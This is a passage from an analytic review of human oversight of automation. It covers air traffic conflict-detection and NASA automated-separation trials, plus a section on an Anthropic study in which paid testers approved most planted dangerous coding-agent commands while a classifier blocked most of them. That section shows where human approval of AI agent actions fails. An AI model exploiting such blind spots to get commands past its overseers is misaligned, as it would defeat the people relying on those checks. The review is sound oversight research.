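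Mercer, Gomez and colleagues reported in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* that controllers gave this instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves and in 49% when the software had found it. In heavier traffic the figures were 64% and 51%. Finding a problem seemed to prepare a person to solve it, as Endsley and Kiris would expect.

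In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, the same team, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, reanalysed only the 60-minute runs, leaving out the 20-minute ones. The gap shrank to 53% against 51%. The average times even went the other way, at 68 seconds for conflicts that the controllers had found and 45 seconds for those that the software had found, although with eight people the difference was not statistically significant. When the software did the finding, controllers reported less work and answered questions about the traffic with similar accuracy, but took roughly a second longer to answer.

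Screen recordings partly explain the puzzling result. A controller who had been following the traffic would sometimes spot a conflict, decide how to handle it and then wait, because the instruction fitted better into a larger plan a minute later. A controller whose screen had just lit up fixed the problem at once. So a long response time could mean either confusion or good planning.

The researchers reported other faults in it. When the traffic reappeared, its labels sometimes overlapped, and the controller had to tidy them before acting. Controllers who forgot to press the key the moment they found a conflict looked faster than they were. If a controller turned an aircraft to solve a conflict, the screen could go blank while the aircraft was still on its detour, so nobody could see when to turn it back. Controllers could bring the picture back by hand, but some found this cumbersome, which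 may have led them to use cruder fixes such as a change of altitude.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that losing detection slows controllers down, and better evidence that it shifts them from planning to fixing one problem at a time. The team did not intend the blank screen as a design for a real control room. They also did not measure conflicts that the software had missed, which is where a supervisor matters most. The two analyses are a reason for caution about the rest of this literature, because data from one group of eight controllers in one week supported different conclusions depending on whether the short runs were included.

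### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a comparable test of people and AI agents, with a large enough sample. In the post, the AI company explained why its coding agent would by default stop asking users to approve each action and would instead have an action classifier check the actions.

An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the agent showed a normal approval prompt, but the researchers had replaced its text with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic also tested its classifier on the same commands.

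The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. Simple subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
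| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 13.6% for the tester alone. Having a person read every prompt adds about half a percentage point to the classifier's catch rate.

The testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, which made them less useful as a second line of defence. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands that it let through, or 16. They caught 6, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%.

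Complacency does not explain this, because the testers were working through ordinary approval prompts without a classifier to rely on. More likely, some commands look harmless. A command that uploads a file to an outside server may read exactly like one that uploads it to the company's own, and a person or program that judges by the text alone will miss the difference. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two of them could account for most of the 116, and the six would be weaker evidence about people in general.

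The calculation also applies to people who review every command the way these testers did. The table doesn't show whether someone who saw only a few doubtful cases a day would look harder at each one or assume that the classifier had already dealt with anything serious.

Testers also got worse with exposure. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but the testers had to click each time, so habit is a likelier cause than lapses in attention. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers placed the command at random. If they did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

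Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. Even near the start of a session, the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. If they had all kept up that early rate, they would have caught about 180, less than a fifth as many as the classifier, so shorter sessions and more breaks would not close the gap.

Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison is incomplete. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 but been useless. The real false alarm rates are probably low, because users approve nearly all prompts in daily work and a classifier that blocked many ordinary commands would drive them away.

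### Setting the two kinds of experiment side by side

The biggest difference between the air traffic experiments and Anthropic's is that nobody in Anthropic's did the work by hand. The air traffic experiments had controllers do the same job in two roles and measured the difference between the roles. Anthropic compared people who approved commands with a program that checked them, and did not test whether developers who type their own commands would have caught more. Its experiment therefore shows that approving was a weak safeguard in these conditions, but not that approving is worse than doing the work by hand.

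The result bears on the 1998 panel's hope that controllers would review each suggested action if they had to carry it out by hand. The testers had to act on every prompt, and most did not review the prompts well enough to stop a clearly dangerous command. This may be because a click is less work than reading out an instruction to a pilot. It could also be that requiring an action, whatever it is, does not make people think about the hundredth routine item.

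The problems also differ in how long people have to catch them. A conflict develops over minutes on a screen the controller keeps looking at, so a controller who overlooks it at first may see it thirty seconds later. This may be why watching made Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers slower to detect conflicts without making them miss more. An approval prompt gives the user one chance to refuse, and noticing the problem later doesn't help if the command has already deleted the folder. Watching an agent while it works is closer to the controller's position than answering its prompts.

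The participants also differed. The controllers held licences for the work they were simulating or had retired from it, and they had spent years learning to recognise trouble. Anthropic describes its testers as paid professionals but does not say how much programming they had done, and none of them knew the project. A developer might recognise at once that a folder holds the only copy of the customer records, but the testers had no such knowledge and no records to lose. They did know that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than a developer working alone at the end of an afternoon.

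Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it published the result to justify a product change that lets customers run the agent for longer without stopping. The vendor's record of who clicked what protects against miscounting, but not against a choice of dangerous commands that favors the kind the classifier was built to catch. Such a choice would inflate the classifier's 89% more than it would lower the testers' 13.6%, though a modest bias could not account for the whole gap. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on their catch rate is only about two percentage points, so a repeat by a group with no product to sell would be more useful than a larger sample.

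For these reasons, 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous commands that a company's own developers would catch, just as 65% is not a reliable estimate of the share of conflicts that working controllers would miss. Experiments can show whether a change helps or hurts oversight, and why, because the researcher can vary one thing and hold the rest constant, as in the 1997 runs with direct routes. But the rates they measure depend on the set-up. Real work has higher stakes, which should raise the catch rate, but dangerous commands are far rarer than one per session, which should lower it. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

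In theory, the gap between watching and acting should widen when problems are rarer, but none of these experiments varied how often problems occurred. A researcher who has a controller for three days can't wait 167 hours for something to go wrong. In the 1997 runs, the scripted pilots deviated more than a dozen times each, and in Anthropic's test, every tester encountered a dangerous command. People who supervise very reliable software encounter almost no such problems, and these experiments don't show how that affects them.

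## Control-room simulations: controllers in charge of software that separates aircraft

In the controlled experiments, controllers mostly watched pilots or used aids that alerted them to conflicts. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California instead put controllers in charge of software that kept the aircraft apart. Between 2007 and 2012 they ran human-in-the-loop simulations with up to three times the traffic levels of the time. A July 2008 trial included scripted emergencies, but the others dealt mainly with routine operations.

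### How NASA divided the work

The trials tested the Advanced Airspace Concept, NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger's plan for automated separation. The first of its two software layers, the Auto-Resolver, deals with conflicts more than three minutes away. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes its steps. The program picks the best aircraft to move, ranks the possible manoeuvres and works out a full route for the first one. It then checks that the aircraft can fly the route and that the route does not cause another conflict. If either check fails, the program tries the next manoeuvre. The computer sends the finished route to the aircraft by data link.

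The second layer, TSAFE, handles conflicts less than three minutes away, which are usually ones the computer found late. There is no time to plan a route, so TSAFE calculates a turn for one or both aircraft and sends it when two minutes remain. The turn avoids the immediate danger but leaves the aircraft on a heading that does not lead to its destination. In the 2010 trial the controller had to give each of these aircraft a new route, but by 2012 the software did this.

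*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, reports that in the 2010 trial the Auto-Resolver could send a route on its own only if the route turned the aircraft by 60 degrees or less, changed its altitude by less than 2,200 feet and changed its speed by 50 knots or less. The software passed any route outside these limits to the controller. It also handed aircraft over between sectors, while the controller steered them around storms and kept arrivals on schedule. This division of work is about level 7 on Sheridan's scale.

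A controller's screen normally labels every aircraft in the sector with its details, but with 50 aircraft the labels would cover one another. NASA's screen therefore showed most aircraft as small arrowheads with an altitude, and opened a full label only when a conflict was close or the controller asked for one. A list of predicted conflicts had a coloured box beside each pair of aircraft, and yellow meant that the controller had to solve that conflict. When a conflict was less than three minutes away, both aircraft turned red and their labels showed the turn that TSAFE was about to send.

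Homola and colleagues acknowledged that controllers build up their picture of the traffic partly by reading and handling the full labels, so removing those labels also removes some of the work that keeps controllers in the loop.

### Triple traffic in 2007

The 2007 trial compared three ways of solving conflicts at one, two and three times current traffic. In the manual version, participants planned each new route with a computer drawing tool. In the semi-automatic version, they could also ask the Auto-Resolver for a route, then send, change or discard it. In the automatic version, the software solved the conflicts alone. Software found the conflicts in all three, so even the manual version gave participants more help than controllers had at the time.

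Four retired controllers and five students who knew aviation took part. Their airspace held an average of 30 aircraft at the lowest traffic level, 60 at the middle level and 90 at the highest. Half an hour of traffic at these levels produced about 6, 42 and 90 conflicts. Tripling the traffic multiplied the conflicts by about 15, from roughly one every five minutes to one every 20 seconds.

Participants could barely manage double traffic by hand but handled it comfortably with the Auto-Resolver's help. At triple traffic, manual control broke down and aircraft lost separation many times. The semi-automatic version was workable, but the researchers thought that even a small distraction, such as a spilled cup of coffee, would have been too much for a controller. Homola found that automation reduced workload and improved safety and efficiency, mostly at the higher traffic levels, and that participants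 generally accepted its solutions.

### Long shifts in 2010

In early 2010 the NASA team built a control room in which the software sent most of its solutions without controller approval. They began with 30-minute runs at about one and a half times and twice current traffic. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) reported low average workloads at both levels, from 1.8 to 2.3 on a scale of 1 to 6. But losses of separation rose from 2 at the lower level to 18 at the higher one, although traffic was only about a third heavier. Controllers called the operation safe in 90.6% of their ratings at the lower level and 67.5% at the higher.

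One small sector received 55% of all TSAFE turns, although it ranked third out of four in traffic, because many of its aircraft were climbing from nearby airports or descending to them. Software predicts the path of a climbing aircraft less accurately than that of a level one, so it finds conflicts involving climbing aircraft later.

The same trial included four three-hour runs, one per afternoon. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports fifteen participants, who were active and recently retired controllers and supervisors, although the detailed lists in the trial's papers add up to fewer. They worked eight sectors in one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks. Each run had either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, and one sector held more than 60 at its peak, over three times the normal threshold of 18. The team made the runs long so that boredom,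 fatigue and shift changes could have an effect.

Workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft. Two runs with heavy traffic had nearly the same number of aircraft in the first hour, but controllers reported much more work in the one that began with storms. They described the work as intense after hours with storms and tight schedules, but after quiet hours they called it "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in.

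Controllers sent 5,059 of the 7,296 instructions to aircraft, which surprised the researchers. Only 8% of the controllers' instructions dealt with conflicts. Most of the rest kept arrivals on time, avoided storms or put aircraft back on their routes. This other work may have kept controllers from getting bored, but it also competed with supervision for their attention, and complacency tends to appear when tasks compete in this way.

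Aircraft lost separation 42 times in the twelve hours, or about once every 17 minutes across the eight sectors. For comparison, the FAA counted 681 of the more serious controller errors nationwide in 2005, about one every 13 hours. The two counts use different definitions, and eight of the simulated losses only just broke the 5-mile minimum, but the simulated rate was still far too high for this version of the system to go into service.

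Prevot's team reviewed the recordings and allowed each loss of separation to have more than one cause. They blamed late or missing detection of the conflict in 64% of cases, new conflicts after a TSAFE turn in 24%, and controllers' mistakes in 12%. Homola and colleagues traced every loss back through the computer's records. None came directly from a conflict that the computer had found more than three minutes ahead. In 22 of the 42 losses, a TSAFE turn either caused the loss or failed to prevent it.

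Over the course of an afternoon, the controllers' average acceptance rating for the system fell from 7.15 out of 10 in the first hour to 6.56 in the third. The share of ratings in which they judged the operation uncontrollable rose from about 16% to about 25%, and nearly half the losses came in the third hour. Fatigue is one possible explanation, but in two of the four runs the storms were also worst in that hour.

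### Four stages in 2012

*Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes an August 2012 trial in which the team moved the work of separating aircraft to software in four stages. Five controllers worked neighbouring high-altitude sectors near Cleveland, with two area supervisors. All seven were FAA managers qualified as controllers, one of them recently retired. Each stage had six 40-minute runs, and traffic increased with the level of automation.

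| Stage | Traffic level (aircraft per sector) | What the software added | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | A list of predicted conflicts | 2 |
| Second | 22 | Automatic handovers for a quarter of the aircraft, and checks on routes the controller was planning | 6 |
| Third | 27 | Suggested solutions, which the controller could send to half the aircraft by data link | 15 |
| Fourth | 36 | Solving most conflicts and sending the solutions itself | 2 |

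Mercer and colleagues give the total and the third stage's share, and report that the first and fourth stages were equally safe. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) gives the fourth stage's count of two, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction. Cabrall's team blamed both of the fourth-stage losses of separation on the simulation. In one, the person playing a pilot ignored an instruction, and in the other the scenario had placed two departing aircraft too close together.

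In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) found that average workload was about 3 out of 6 in the first three stages and just under 2 in the fourth, which also had the highest acceptance. Workload, awareness and acceptance matched the researchers' predictions in every stage except the third. In that stage, controllers judged the operation unsafe in 40% of their ratings.

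The third stage is closest to level 4, the highest level of automation that the National Research Council panel of 1998 wanted for risky decisions. Its poor result does not refute the panel, because the researchers had also given controllers 50% more aircraft than in the first stage, and controllers were still responsible for separating all of them. Mercer's team suspected that some of the controllers' own solutions led to further conflicts. Still, the result suggests that controllers cannot handle much more traffic with software that only gives advice, which fits the earlier experiment in which such advice left their workload unchanged. A provider that wants to double its traffic would need something like the fourth stage.

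The evidence for the fourth stage is weaker than it looks in the table. That stage always came last, so the controllers had the most practice by then. Their high awareness scores also came from self-rated questionnaires, and controllers in the earlier experiments did not notice their own decline.

### Passive and active supervisors

In the fourth stage, controllers could also type a two-letter command to block the software from sending any conflict solution to a chosen aircraft. The block lasted until they lifted it or handed the aircraft over. They blocked 100 aircraft during the six runs, usually both aircraft in a conflict. The blocks they lifted had lasted just under two minutes on average.

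The five controllers used this power very differently. The controller in sector 38 solved many conflicts before the software started on them, blocked aircraft more often than anyone else and kept the blocks on longer. He said he did not always trust the computer's solutions, and described one case where he saw a possible loss of separation before the computer detected it and handled it his own way. The controller in sector 49 let the software solve the largest share of conflicts and never rated the workload above 2.

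Personality may explain only part of this. Sector 38 was narrow and had many aircraft climbing or descending, while sector 49 gave its controller more time and space than any other. The controllers did not swap sectors, so the trial cannot separate the effect of personality from the effect of the sector. The controller in sector 59 criticised several of the software's decisions but still mostly left it alone. He shared a room with the controller from sector 49, and Cabrall and colleagues thought he might have picked up the passive style there.

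All five controllers kept their sectors safe, and the researchers took the variety of styles as a sign of a flexible design. For oversight, it matters more which style would work better after a serious failure. The active controller had more practice and probably knew the traffic better, but also had more work and could have made mistakes the software would not have. These runs had no scripted failures, so they can't show which style would work better.

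### Authority to overrule the software

Controllers cannot separate aircraft by hand at the traffic levels that justify automation. In the 2007 trial, people failed at triple traffic even though software found the conflicts for them. After the long runs in 2010, controllers said it would have been "almost impossible" to tell without the software whether a conflict was imminent. A sector with 18 aircraft has 153 pairs to check, and one with 60 has 1,770.

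A controller in such a sector may have the formal right to overrule the software but cannot choose to work without it, so the controller has authority in name only. The problem gets worse as the software improves, because a provider with better software will accept more traffic. A company that uses AI agents because they write more code than its staff can read has put its reviewers in a similar position.

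Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to have enough understanding and control. The NASA trials are easier to test against these requirements if we split understanding into information and skill, and control into time and the power to change the outcome.

Controllers had a list of the conflicts the software had found, showing each pair of aircraft, the time left and what the software was doing about it. To spot conflicts it had missed, they had only arrowheads and altitudes on a crowded screen. Their tool for checking a new route also used the computer's predictions, so it could not reveal an error in them. They still rated their understanding of the situation at 6.33 out of 7 in the shorter 2010 runs, and they probably did understand the part of it that the screen showed.

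The time a controller had to object depended on when the software found the conflict. The 2012 design could show a conflict ten minutes ahead but did not send a solution until at most eight minutes remained, so a controller had up to two minutes to object. For TSAFE turns, the controller had one minute, or no time if the conflict appeared with less than two minutes left. All 42 losses of separation in the long 2010 runs came from conflicts that the software found with less than three minutes left or never found. One controller wrote that responsibility becomes a "VERY grey area" if the computer leaves a person only a minute or two.

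The participants were current FAA managers or retired controllers who had learned to separate traffic by hand. Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies here, because someone trained only to supervise might not have been able to see the conflict in sector 38 before the computer did. Even the participants' skill was enough only to handle one conflict at a time, not to run the whole sector.

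Controllers gained more power to change the outcome between trials. In 2010 the researchers deliberately gave them no way to switch TSAFE off, and one participant said that the controller and the automation sometimes "fought against each other". Prevot's team found overlapping solutions from the controller and TSAFE in 12% of the losses of separation. The block command of 2012 largely removed this problem for individual aircraft, but it does not help a controller who distrusts the software altogether, for example because its wind forecast is wrong for the whole sector.

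How bad that situation would be depends on what has failed. In the long 2010 runs, the software found about 29 conflicts an hour in each sector, or one every two minutes. A skilled controller might solve that many by hand, but would handle arrival schedules and storms less well. If the controller can't trust the software to detect conflicts, solving them by hand is not a fallback, because the controller has to find them first. The supervisor could stop more aircraft from entering the sector, but those already inside would take many minutes to leave.

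So controllers had more than nominal authority. They could overrule the software on conflicts it found early, and in 2012 some of them often did. They had little real authority over conflicts it found late and almost none over those it missed, and these two kinds posed most of the danger. They also had no say in whether to depend on the software for detection.

### What the controllers' approval is worth

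Controllers rated the acceptability of their role in the long 2010 runs at 4.33 out of 5, which seems to count against this criticism, since experienced controllers who felt like figureheads would presumably have complained. After low-workload runs, the researchers asked controllers whether they would rather do any tasks themselves, and in 16 of 33 cases they named none.

But people can find a role acceptable without having much authority in it. Controllers gave these ratings after runs in which the software usually worked and a loss of separation had no consequences. They might rate the role differently if they had to explain a real collision to investigators. They also rated it higher than the software's urgent decisions, which received 2.89 out of 5.

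Controllers' more specific answers are better evidence. Of the 17 responses in which controllers asked for more control, 13 included a request to approve climbs and descents, and 8 included a request to solve short-term conflicts by hand. The recordings showed problems in the same areas. Of the losses of separation, 69% involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending, and all involved conflicts that were detected late or missed. Controllers seem to have been good judges of where they lacked authority, even if their overall approval is weak evidence of whether they had enough.

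### Does a duty to oversee hide bad software?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has argued that human oversight can do harm when people are unable to carry it out. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence that people cannot do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without addressing their problems. Time is part of the difficulty, and Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

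In air traffic control, the argument would be that a provider whose software is not safe enough to run alone puts a controller in front of the screen and tells the regulator that a human is in charge. The regulator approves the system. When the software misses a conflict that the controller could not have caught, the controller takes the blame for the accident.

NASA's 2012 rules partly address this. The controller and the software were jointly responsible for separation, but a controller would not be accountable for a loss of separation if the software had failed to detect the conflict, raise an alert or issue a TSAFE turn. Under this rule, the provider cannot blame the controller for its software's failures. The rule also matches the views controllers gave in 2010. Everyone who answered said that controllers should be responsible once they step in, but some added that this assumed they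 had enough time to fix the problem.

Separation is also easier to measure than, say, the fairness of a benefits decision. A regulator can count how often aircraft come too close and judge the software by that count. NASA's team did this, and responded to the 42 losses of separation by working on better conflict detection instead of asking controllers to watch more closely.

The reply works better against unfair blame than against unjustified approval, because a regulator might still count on the controller to catch conflicts the software misses when deciding whether it is safe enough. These trials don't support doing so, and a cautious regulator would assume that the controller catches none of them. The rule also gives controllers less reason to look for missed conflicts, since they aren't accountable for them. This probably matters little, because controllers had little chance of finding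 those conflicts at double traffic.

### Limits of the simulations

Controllers in these trials supervised the software for no more than a few days at each level of automation, so the trials cannot show how much skill controllers would lose over months or years, or whether the active supervisors would gradually become passive. Trust in the software's advice rose a little over the two weeks in 2012, but the researchers could not tell how far it would rise or whether it would stay in line with the software's reliability.

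The NASA researchers were testing a concept that their own centre had developed. They published the losses and complaints along with the good results, which is reassuring, but a team with no stake in the concept might have designed harder tests. The most automated conditions also assumed that every aircraft had data link, which no real airspace could count on at the time. Most of the current controllers were managers, who may be more open to new systems than their staff, and the groups were so small that one or two people could change the average.

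The software also failed too often to test how well people supervise very reliable software. The long 2010 runs had 42 losses of separation, an average of 3.5 for each of the twelve controller positions on the roster, over eight hours of controlling per position. Working controllers might not have that many in a decade. The participants therefore had recent experience of the software failing, and had learned to watch climbing and descending aircraft most closely.

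## Failure tests: controllers taking over from automation

The failures in the long 2010 runs were accidental, because the software was not yet good enough. In July 2008, researchers at NASA Ames had caused failures on purpose when testing the same concept of automated separation. They scripted emergencies into the traffic to see what happened when a conflict appeared too late for the usual planning, and published the results in 2009.

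### Scripted emergencies in July 2008

The software separated all the aircraft, at double and triple traffic. Most conflicts were routine, but the researchers added near-term conflicts, which appear with only a few minutes left to resolve them. In real airspace, this can happen when an aircraft climbs or turns in a way the computer couldn't predict from its planned route. The scripts produced about one near-term conflict every 13 minutes.

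In one version of the trial, the software sent an urgent manoeuvre on its own when 90 seconds remained. In the other, the controller had to issue it.

The system resolved between 98.13% and 99.87% of the routine conflicts but only about 75% of the scripted ones, so a scripted conflict was at least 13 times as likely to go unresolved. Nearly all the losses of separation came from conflicts that the software detected less than three minutes ahead.

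These figures make it hard to give the system a single safety score. Suppose it solves 99.87% of routine conflicts and 75% of sudden ones. If one conflict in 20 is sudden, it solves 98.6% overall, and nine-tenths of its failures are sudden conflicts. If one in 1,000 is sudden, it solves about 99.85%, and most of its failures are routine. The right mix depends on how often real aircraft do something unexpected, but the researchers had to choose a mix when they wrote the scripts.

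Controllers reported low workload throughout, so being too busy probably doesn't explain the failures. But an average can hide a short peak, and 2.25 emergencies of 90 seconds each take up only a little over three minutes of a half-hour run.

Ninety seconds also leaves little time to resolve a conflict. In NASA's 2015 experiment, retired controllers took 45 seconds on average to send an instruction after the software showed them a conflict. A jet flying at 450 knots in an ordinary bank turns about one degree a second, so a 30-degree turn takes another 30 seconds. That leaves 15 seconds for the pilot to understand the instruction and start the turn. A turn starts to help before it is complete, but a controller who is slower than average has almost no margin.

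The controller's planning tool is little use by then. *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes the workstation that NASA used in its 2010 trial. When a controller drew a new route, the tool placed the first turn two minutes ahead of the aircraft to give the crew time to receive the route and carry it out. With 90 seconds left, the aircraft would lose separation before reaching that turn, so the controller would have to give up the tool and tell the pilot to turn.

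The NASA team concluded that relying on a person as the backup in such cases, which is the more usual plan, would be bad design. In the 2010 version, the software handled every time-critical conflict. Prevot and colleagues make the software the safety net "in dire situations" and leave the controller the decisions that need experience and ingenuity.

The change removed the dependence on a fast human response, but aircraft still lost separation when the software missed a conflict or detected it late. Software can send a turn faster than a person can, but the aircraft takes just as long to make it.

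### Two failures of coordination

Two of the problems in the 2008 trial arose between the software and the controller. In one, they turned aircraft in opposing directions.

A controller and the software can fail to resolve a conflict even if both act sensibly. Two aircraft flying head-on move apart if both turn right or both turn left. But if the software turns one right while the controller turns the other left, both move towards the same side and the conflict remains. The airborne collision avoidance system avoids this because the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates its orders, but a controller with seconds to act can't easily find out what a program is about to do.

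Extra help can therefore make an emergency worse. Here the human and the software worked against each other, as they still did at times in the long 2010 runs. A designer who adds a human to catch the software's failures may wrongly assume that the human will at worst do nothing.

The other failure involved a flight whose data link had broken. The software sent its instructions by data link, so the controller had to speak to this pilot by radio. But the display never highlighted the flight, and nothing prompted the controller to call.

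This is a serious problem for management by exception, which works only if the software recognises every case it cannot handle. Prevot and colleagues require the software to warn controllers early enough for an informed decision when it can't solve a conflict without them. The flight with the broken data link shows how a design can fail to meet this requirement, leaving controllers with only nominal authority over an aircraft that needs help but looks like all the others.

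A designer can fix this fault by making the software highlight any aircraft that does not acknowledge a message, but the next fault is harder to anticipate. Dekker and Woods had warned that someone has to decide in advance when an alarm should sound, and in 2008 the chosen conditions did not cover a flight that needed one.

### Three controllers who expected trouble

The 2008 controller results come from three people, so one person's habit, such as stepping in early, would affect a third of the data. Running more scenarios with the same people would not change that. The trial is good evidence that certain failures can happen, since one example is enough, but poor evidence about how often controllers in general would rescue a conflict, or whether the software or the controller is better at issuing urgent manoeuvres.

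The emergencies were also far more frequent in the trial than in real operations. At the trial's rate, a controller working 1,000 hours a year would face 4,500 sudden conflicts. Participants could therefore learn within an hour to expect them.

This probably made them better at taking over. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a EUROCONTROL study of recovery from system failures, cites research by Venda and Lomov which found that operators were more likely to take over successfully if they thought a failure was probable. On the other hand, the participants had much less practice with the new system than working controllers would eventually have. But that practice would consist mostly of watching the software succeed, so it seems unlikely to make up for no longer expecting failures.

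### Failures that people did not expect

A better test of surprise would have the software work well for a while and then fail without warning. Shorrock and Straeter review several experiments of roughly this kind, most of them with people who were not controllers or pilots.

In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had students monitor simulated air traffic for two hours, some of them with an aid that pointed out conflicts. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. The two groups detected conflicts equally well, although the researchers had expected the students with the aid to become complacent and miss more.

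A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests why. People without pilot training steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engines. The routine sometimes missed malfunctions, and participants were much worse at catching them than when they watched the engines without the automation. When watching the engines was their only task, participants did as well with the automation as without it. Thackray and Touchstone's students also had only one task. A controller who supervises software while rerouting aircraft around storms is more like the participants who had three tasks.

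The 1993 experiment also varied the pattern of failures. Participants were 60% less likely to catch a failure when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it went up and down. This supports the idea that people learn to stop checking when automation performs steadily.

Evidence is mixed on whether people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. The 1993 experiment found that average reliability made no difference. Another 1993 study, by May and colleagues, compared reliabilities from 12% to 98% and found that people detected fewer failures as reliability rose. Even 98% is far below the reliability controllers would need for real traffic, and a program that mishandles one case in 50 often reminds its supervisor that it can fail.

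Better displays may not stop people from missing automation failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. The twelve participants were no better at detecting failures.

These experiments mostly test whether people notice a failure, but people then have to take over as well. The results on taking over fit the theory more closely. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment on levels of automation, people took longest to recover when the software had been making the decisions, and recovered fastest when they had worked out the options and chosen one themselves and the software had only carried it out. In Kessel and Wickens's 1982 tracking experiment, people who had first done the task by hand were better at noticing failures when they later supervised it. Those who had only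 supervised did significantly worse when they switched to manual control. Bainbridge predicted the same for operators who had never run a plant by hand.

Researchers who simulate air traffic have to choose between expert participants and large samples. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used 204 students, 102 for each of its two versions of the software, and paid a bonus for good performance. That sample is large enough to detect a modest difference, but students have no habits from a career in the job to fall back on or lose. *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, an experiment at Delft that also included an automation failure, had eight participants. NASA's study used three controllers.

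Sessions are also short. The scenario in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* had eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with the advanced automation malfunctioning. Participants had little time to become complacent. The malfunctions also always came last, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of fatigue or practice.

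In 2001 Low and Donohoe simulated two radar faults for controllers who had been directing traffic themselves. They did this over three days, in emergency training exercises for two sectors around London with medium to heavy traffic. One fault removed the whole radar picture, and the other left the aircraft on the screen without their call signs or heights. The researchers tracked the controllers' eyes and tested what they knew about the traffic.

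When the labels vanished, the controllers searched the screen more slowly and concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick, paying little or no attention to the rest. When the whole picture disappeared, they kept looking around the blank screen for a while as if the aircraft were still there. As the failure went on, they lost track of where aircraft were, although they still remembered other information about the flights. The loss of position is to be expected, because an aircraft at 250 knots covers about four miles a minute and its remembered position is soon wrong.

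These controllers had the best possible start. They had built up their picture of the traffic by directing it themselves, and the emergency exercises probably led them to expect a problem. A supervisor of automated separation would start with a weaker picture and more aircraft.

### What control rooms do when the system goes down

Shorrock and Straeter also interviewed 31 staff at four European centres to learn what happens in real control rooms. They excluded one interview, with a military controller, from the study. Fewer than a third of the interviewees were controllers, and the rest were engineers, supervisors, managers and investigators. This mix suits the subject, because when the system fails, engineers have to repair it while controllers keep the traffic safe without it.

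The centres did not have automated separation, so the failures involved radar, radio, telephones and the computers that handle flight plans. Some had no effect on the service, such as when one centre lost all its radar for 100 seconds early one morning. Another centre lost sixty communication lines, including its telephone links to airports, for six to eight hours. Traffic was light, but controllers had always used speed-dial buttons and did not have the airports' numbers, so supervisors had to give them out.

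The main remedy for a serious failure is to stop more aircraft from coming in. When one centre loses its flight data, it cuts incoming traffic to zero and recalls all staff to the control room. Controllers work in pairs, one talking to the pilots while the other writes out the flight details by hand and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Once the operation is stable, managers let traffic build up again.

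This remedy depends on having spare people and a sector that a person can run by hand. The case for automated separation rests on running sectors that a person could not run by hand, and savings on staff could remove the spare people. Shorrock and Straeter ask how a centre that sets its staffing partly by its automation would find extra people when the automation fails. Staff at one centre already thought a major failure would be hard to cover.

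All the centres had procedures for aircraft in trouble, but only two had procedures to help controllers when the centre's own systems failed. The better set of procedures gave each role a short brief for every failure the centre had identified. Even where procedures existed, some controllers did not know them well or had not had refresher training. Some centres practised radar failures every year, while another offered little practice of any kind. In two centres, only the older controllers had learned to keep aircraft apart without radar.

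Some staff said better equipment had left controllers less prepared for failures. An older controller remembered frequent radar and radio failures, which had at least taught people what to do. Younger controllers had rarely seen a failure, and some older colleagues thought they trusted the equipment too much, while the younger controllers thought the older ones were suspicious of technology. Both may have been right, since each group had learned from the equipment it started on.

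A failure can also disable a safeguard against its own consequences. At one centre, when the computer that combines several radars fails, controllers switch to a single radar to get a picture back. The ground-based conflict alert stays off until engineers restore the full system, so controllers are without it when they are busiest.

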